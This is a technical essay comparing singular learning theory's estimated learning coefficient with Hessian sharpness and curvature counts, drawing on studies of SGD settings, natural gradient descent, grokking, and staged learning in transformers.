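Curvature gives a less definite prediction for momentum. With the full gradient, momentum μ raises the stability limit from 2/η to 2(1 + μ)/η. At a learning rate of 0.05, momentum of 0.9 therefore raises the limit from 40 to 76. The higher limit permits sharper minima, but this momentum also makes gradient noise act roughly as it would at a tenfold larger learning rate, which often favours flatter ones. Lau and colleagues compared λ̂ with accuracy and training loss, not with a Hessian statistic, so the momentum runs can't show whether λ̂ and sharpness diverged.

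The sampler settings probably made λ̂ behave more like a measure of sharpness. Each estimate used at most 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, which kept the variance of the samples below about 0.0006 in every curved direction. On a quadratic loss with n = 50,000, a direction with curvature h well below 0.25 then adds about 1.4h to λ̂, instead of ½. Most curvatures in a trained network are close to zero, so λ̂ here may be largely a rescaled sum of the curvatures in the shallow directions.

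Confidence could also have lowered both measures. ResNet18 was trained with cross-entropy, and the curvature of this loss shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. With two classes, the curvature with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It falls from about 0.01 at p = 0.99 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Lau and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of steps, so the runs with higher learning rates may simply have become more confident. Confidence is a less likely explanation for the batch-size results. In 100,000 steps, a run with batches of 1,024 passes through the data about 2,000 times and a run with batches of 16 only 32 times, yet the smaller batches gave the lower λ̂.

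In further runs, stronger weight decay also lowered λ̂, but the estimator is unreliable in those runs. Training with weight decay stops where the slope of the loss balances the slope of the penalty. The sampler used the loss without the penalty, so the trained weights were on a slope instead of at a minimum. Cai's calculation for a linear loss shows that a slope lowers λ̂ even without curvature.

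Comparing runs at equal loss would avoid some of these problems. Rofin and colleagues did this while fine-tuning four language models with about a billion parameters each. At the same fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates left the models worse at six tests of general ability and rotated their internal representations further from those of the original model. The learning rate therefore affects which of several solutions with equal fine-tuning loss a large network reaches. They connect the effect to sharpness but did not measure λ̂, so their experiment does not show whether degeneracy would explain it better.

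### Natural gradient descent

Changing the algorithm could be a stronger test than changing its settings. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. At a minimum that reproduces the true distribution, this matrix equals the Hessian, so near such a minimum the algorithm takes relatively long steps in shallow directions and short steps in steep ones.

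In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) predicted that this would drive training away from degenerate regions, where F has many tiny eigenvalues. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Natural gradient descent gave a higher λ̂ than SGD across a range of network sizes. It also gave a higher Hessian trace throughout training in the run where they compared traces.

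The curvature account makes the same prediction. To keep the inverse from blowing up, Saghir and colleagues added a small positive number κ to every eigenvalue of F. Near a minimum where F equals the Hessian, one step with learning rate η changes a displacement z in a direction with curvature h to

(1 − ηh/(h + κ)) z.

With their learning rate of 0.01, the factor lies between 0.99 and 1 for every positive h, so natural gradient descent is stable at any minimum, however sharp. SGD with the same learning rate is unstable at minima where any curvature exceeds 200. Natural gradient descent can therefore reach sharper minima as well as less degenerate ones, so the comparison does not distinguish the degeneracy account from the curvature account.

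Saghir and colleagues also started both algorithms from the same partly trained network, after λ̂ had stabilized under SGD. λ̂ often rose after the switch to natural gradient descent, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. Longer steps alone did not have this effect, since raising SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 sharply reduced the loss but did not increase λ̂. This is good evidence that the algorithm matters, but sharper minima would also raise λ̂ if the extra curvature is in directions near the threshold.

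λ̂ did differ from sharpness late in training, when it levelled off under both algorithms while the Hessian trace kept falling. The quadratic formula allows this because each steep direction contributes almost exactly ½ to λ̂, however steep it is. A count of curved directions would level off in the same way, so the difference is not evidence that λ̂ measured anything beyond the Hessian.

### A formula for grokking networks

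Grokking is a delay between when a network fits the training data and when it predicts well on new data, and it can last for most of training. The improvement on new data therefore happens among solutions with nearly equal training loss, where the degeneracy and curvature accounts should be easiest to compare.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks that learn addition modulo a prime p. The input x joins two one-hot vectors of length p, one for each number to add, so it has d = 2p entries. Each of K hidden units computes a weighted sum w·x, squares it, and passes the result to p outputs through weights v.

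The learning coefficient of a typical perfect solution follows from counting the independent ways to change the function:

1. A unit has d incoming and p outgoing weights, which makes d + p in total.
2. Multiplying w by a number and dividing v by its square leaves the unit's function unchanged. This removes one direction, so each unit contributes d + p − 1.
3. If the units are in general position, their contributions are independent and add up to K(d + p − 1).
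4. The network can only compute p quadratic functions of d inputs, which have pd(d + 1)/2 coefficients between them. The number of independent directions cannot exceed this.

At such a solution the loss is a smooth valley, so λ is half the number of independent directions. Below the cap,

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

For p = 53, d is 106 and λ is 79K, where K is the number of hidden units. The paper uses 1,024 hidden units, so λ is 80,896, well below the cap of about 150,000.

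The same count is the Hessian rank, so the formula ranks solutions exactly as the rank rule does. The formula also implies that these solutions are barely degenerate. The network has 162,816 parameters, so a nondegenerate minimum would have λ = 81,408, only 512 more than these solutions have.

The formula also overstates λ for this dataset. It assumes that any two distinct quadratic functions differ on at least one input, but every input has exactly one 1 in each half. Adding a constant to one half of a unit's incoming weights and subtracting it from the other half therefore never changes w·x. This symmetry removes another direction per unit and lowers λ to at most 78.5K.

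A stricter limit applies to the training loss, which the researchers used to estimate λ̂. In their baseline setup, they trained on 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible sums, or about 1,123 examples with 53 outputs each. A perfect fit can therefore have at most about 59,500 non-zero Hessian eigenvalues, and in a smooth valley λ can be at most half that number, about 29,750. Typical solutions would reach this limit at about 380 hidden units. At 1,024 units, typical memorising and generalising solutions would both be at the limit, so any difference in λ must come from special structure that the formula does not describe.

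If a solution effectively uses only K_eff of its units, the paper replaces K with K_eff. This gives the right rank if the unused units have zero weights, but not the right λ. An unused unit adds a term no larger than about |v|²|w|⁴ to the loss, with 53 coordinates in v and 106 in w. By the product rule, the learning coefficient of that term is the smaller of 53/2 and 106/4, which are both 26.5. Each unused unit can therefore add up to 26.5 to λ while adding nothing to the rank. In a network that uses 100 of its 300 units, half the rank would be 7,900 and λ could be as high as 13,200. Both are still below the 23,700 of a solution that uses every unit, so rank and degeneracy would again favour the same solution.

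The paper's formulas alone do not show that generalising solutions have the lower λ, as its explanation of grokking requires. For early training, the paper freezes the incoming weights and finds that a memorising solution has λ of at most pK/2, or 26.5K for p = 53. This is lower than the generalising solution's 79K, but the two numbers are not comparable because freezing most of the weights removes directions that the full network has. Ranking the solutions would require computing both values of λ in the same parameter space.

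### Through the grokking transition and beyond

The researchers therefore base the ranking on measurements. With 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds, λ̂ rose to a peak after the network had fitted the training data, then fell as validation accuracy increased sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall, so λ̂, though computed only from the training examples, carried information about generalisation that training accuracy did not. The pattern also appeared with other values of p, hidden widths, learning rates and weight decay strengths. Higher learning rates shortened the delay and lowered the peak of λ̂.

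The Hessian trace followed λ̂ closely, peaking before the transition and then decreasing. Both accounts fit this part of the experiment. The fall in λ̂ is expected if training favors lower λ among solutions with equal loss, and the fall in the trace is expected if it favors flatter minima.

Part of the agreement may come from the sampler. The researchers set nβ to 30 and γ to 5, so the threshold in the quadratic formula was 5/30, or about 0.17, and the short sampling runs of 700 steps raised it further. For curvatures well below the threshold, λ̂ varies with curvature as the trace does. Changing the sampler settings on one trained network changed λ̂ by orders of magnitude, so the researchers compare values only between runs with identical settings and do not treat λ̂ as a direct measurement of λ. Final λ̂ increased linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts, but the formula predicts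 the same for the Hessian rank.

After training and validation accuracy had both levelled off, λ̂ kept falling while the trace began to rise. This is the clearest case in these studies of λ̂ diverging from sharpness. A preference for low λ correctly predicts the fall in λ̂, but a preference for a low trace incorrectly predicts that the trace would also fall.

A change in the Hessian alone can still produce this pattern. Suppose ten steep directions become steeper and 1,000 shallow ones become shallower, on an exactly quadratic loss with a threshold of 1/6:

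| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of each steep direction | 2 | 4 |
| Curvature of each shallow direction | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Trace | 30 | 45 |
| λ̂ from the quadratic formula | 32.9 | 19.4 |

The change in the trace comes mostly from the steep directions, while the change in λ̂ comes mostly from the shallow ones. The paper's interpretation is similar, that weight decay simplifies the network's representation and sharpens the remaining directions. A count of curved directions would therefore explain the divergence as well as λ does. Computing the formula from the eigenvalues before and after the change would show whether any of the divergence remains unexplained.

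Weight decay also makes it harder to interpret the divergence as a preference for degeneracy. It keeps changing the weights after the network has fitted the data, regardless of the volume of low-loss parameters around them. Repeating the run with weight decay switched off after the transition would show whether λ̂ still falls.

### Stages in transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used λ̂ to divide the training of two transformers into stages. One was a small language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression, inferring a linear rule from examples in its input and applying it to a new case.

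They smoothed the curve of λ̂ and placed a stage boundary wherever it was nearly flat when plotted against the logarithm of training time. In the language model, the stages corresponded to learning word-pair statistics, then longer common phrases, and finally an induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. The regression transformer first learned to make the best prediction possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised to the kind of data it had seen in training. Most of the stages coincided with a change in the network's behaviour or internal structure, and runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

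Hoogland and colleagues also compared λ̂ directly with curvature in the regression transformer, and report that Hessian statistics did not show the clear boundaries that λ̂ did. If λ̂ were only a rescaled version of those statistics, both should have shown the same boundaries. This counts against using sharpness as a substitute for λ̂ in a network more complex than the grokking ones.

But the comparison favours λ̂ because λ̂ defined the boundaries. The trace might be flat at other moments when behaviour also changes. A fairer test would record the changes in behaviour first, then measure how well each statistic locates them. It should include the quadratic formula with the sampler's own n, β and γ, since a statistic with a different threshold could miss a change that the formula would show.

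The measurements also cover checkpoints that are not minima, where the slope of the loss affects λ̂. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training only with a sufficiently strong restoring force. The slope still affects these estimates, and a strong restoring force moves the quadratic part of λ̂ towards the trace. The boundaries may therefore reflect changes in slope as well as changes in degeneracy.

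A clear stage boundary also would not show which solution training prefers, because λ̂ might detect change better than the trace even if gradient descent had no preference for degeneracy.

### A solution that appears and then fades

Carroll and colleagues studied a case where the main question is which solution training favors. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on in-context linear regression, drawing tasks from a fixed list of M, with M between 1 and 32,768. Each task is a list of eight numbers, and each input sequence contains 16 noisy examples of one task. They also trained one network with an unlimited supply of tasks.

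A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which fits a rule to the examples with a penalty on large coefficients and works as well on new tasks as on the training tasks. Or it can memorise the M training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. For any finite M, memorising gives lower loss on the training tasks but does worse on other tasks.

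At intermediate values of M, the transformers moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, and their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues also compared all the networks' predictions over training using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the predictions vary most. Two directions captured 27.5 per cent of the variation, and in that plane the paths bent towards ridge regression before turning to the memorising solution.

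The proposed explanation is a tradeoff between loss and λ in the free energy. Ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower λ, so its free energy is lower early on. The memorising solution's free energy becomes lower once the difference in loss outweighs the difference in λ. Carroll and colleagues use the estimates λ̂ for the competing solutions as evidence.

The tradeoff between loss and λ can also explain why M matters. As M grows, the memorising predictor approaches ridge regression, so memorising lowers the loss by less, while storing more tasks plausibly raises λ. With invented numbers, if memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 100, the critical sample size is about 117,000. If a larger M changes these amounts to 0.001 and 200, the critical sample size rises to about 3 million. A network trained for a fixed time might then never switch from ridge regression to memorising.

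The Hessian rank, which counts curved directions, would explain the switch in the same way, because a penalty of half the rank times log n also matters less relative to the loss as n grows. A test could distinguish λ from the rank only if they predicted the switch at different times, and the toy model of superposition could not provide such a test.

If sharpness caused the change instead, the timing of the change should follow the learning-rate schedule. For small steps, SGD implicitly penalizes gradient noise, with a weight proportional to the learning rate. The trade-off between loss and this penalty therefore stays fixed during training if the learning rate is constant. If the learning rate falls, the penalty weakens, and a sharper solution with lower loss can take over. This experiment was not designed to test that prediction, but training the same transformers with several schedules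 would test it.

Differences in learning speed might explain the change without appealing to either account. In Nguyen and Reddy's model of a related classification problem, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, the network learns to use its context faster than it memorises. If ridge regression is also quicker to learn, it could appear first and fade later because memorising takes longer but gives a lower loss. This fading is therefore consistent with the degeneracy account but does not distinguish it from other explanations.

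### Sharpness and complexity together

Most of the evidence so far comes from following one kind of network through training. Another approach is to train many networks and test which measures predict how well they generalise. An earlier study by Jiang and colleagues did this with more than 40 measures and over 10,000 networks. Two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights scored only 0.360 and 0.398 for rank agreement with generalisation, where 1 is perfect.

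Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that combining sharpness and complexity into one formula had discarded information. They kept the two separate and tested the 16 pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures.

The complexity measures were the size of the weight vector, the size of the network's outputs on a reference dataset, the path norm (which sums products of weights along every route from input to output) and the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. They did not include λ̂, the Hessian rank or MacKay's count, so the study cannot be used to decide between the accounts by ranking them against each other.

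Two of the sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian with each direction rescaled by the size of its weight. On the curve ab = 1, the rescaled Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0 at every point. Both measures are therefore constant along the curve, as λ is, and Dinh and colleagues' objection no longer applies in this example. The other two measures use the rise in loss after a finite change to the weights instead of derivatives.

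To score a pair of measures without choosing a formula to combine them, Cheng and colleagues compared every two networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other. They counted how often the supposedly better network had the larger gap between test and training loss. As a second check, they ran a linear regression on the two measures.

Suitable pairs explained generalisation well across many architectures, datasets and training methods, but only partly in some settings. The size of the perturbation mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. Sharpness measured over larger perturbations often worked far better than its infinitesimal version, which sometimes failed.

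This is evidence against relying on second derivatives at a point, and it agrees with the degeneracy account in one respect. A finite perturbation can reveal an increase in loss that the Hessian misses. For example, if the loss grows as z⁴ in some direction, the Hessian is zero in that direction, but a Gaussian perturbation with standard deviation 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0003 on average, as much as it would for a loss of 0.03z².

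The finite-scale quantities λ̂ and λ(ε) fit the result better than λ itself, which is also an infinitesimal measure. The result does not establish whether higher-order degeneracy made the larger perturbations work, because the Hessian can change over a short distance even in a network without fourth-order directions.

The rescaling also hides one important kind of degeneracy. Cheng and colleagues perturbed each weight in proportion to its size, so weights of zero did not move. At the crossing of a²b², both weights are zero, so the measured sharpness is zero at every perturbation size, although λ is 1/2. The measure would also miss an unused hidden unit with zero weights. Adding λ̂ to the list of complexity measures would test the degeneracy account more directly, and adding the quadratic formula would show whether any improvement came from more than the Hessian.

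### Verdicts

The table gives separate conclusions for sharpness and for the number of curved directions, because an observation can rule out one as a substitute for λ̂ without ruling out the other.

| Observation | λ̂ against sharpness | λ̂ against a count of curved directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18: higher learning rates and smaller batches lower λ̂ and raise accuracy | Does not separate | Does not separate |
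| ResNet18: more momentum lowers λ̂ and raises accuracy | Unclear: curvature predictions conflict | Unclear: no count to compare |
| Natural gradient descent gives higher λ̂ and a higher trace than SGD | Does not separate | Does not separate |
| λ̂ levels off while the trace keeps falling, under both algorithms | Separates | Does not separate |
| λ̂ and the trace fall together during grokking | Does not separate | Does not separate |
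| λ̂ keeps falling after grokking while the trace rises | Separates | Does not separate |
| λ̂ shows stage boundaries in a regression transformer that Hessian statistics miss | Separates them as detectors of change, not as preferences | Unclear: needs the quadratic formula at the same settings |
| Ridge regression appears and then fades in transformers | Unclear: depends on the learning-rate schedule | Does not separate |
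| Sharpness over larger perturbations predicts generalisation better | Unclear: no measurement of λ̂ | Unclear: no measurement of either |
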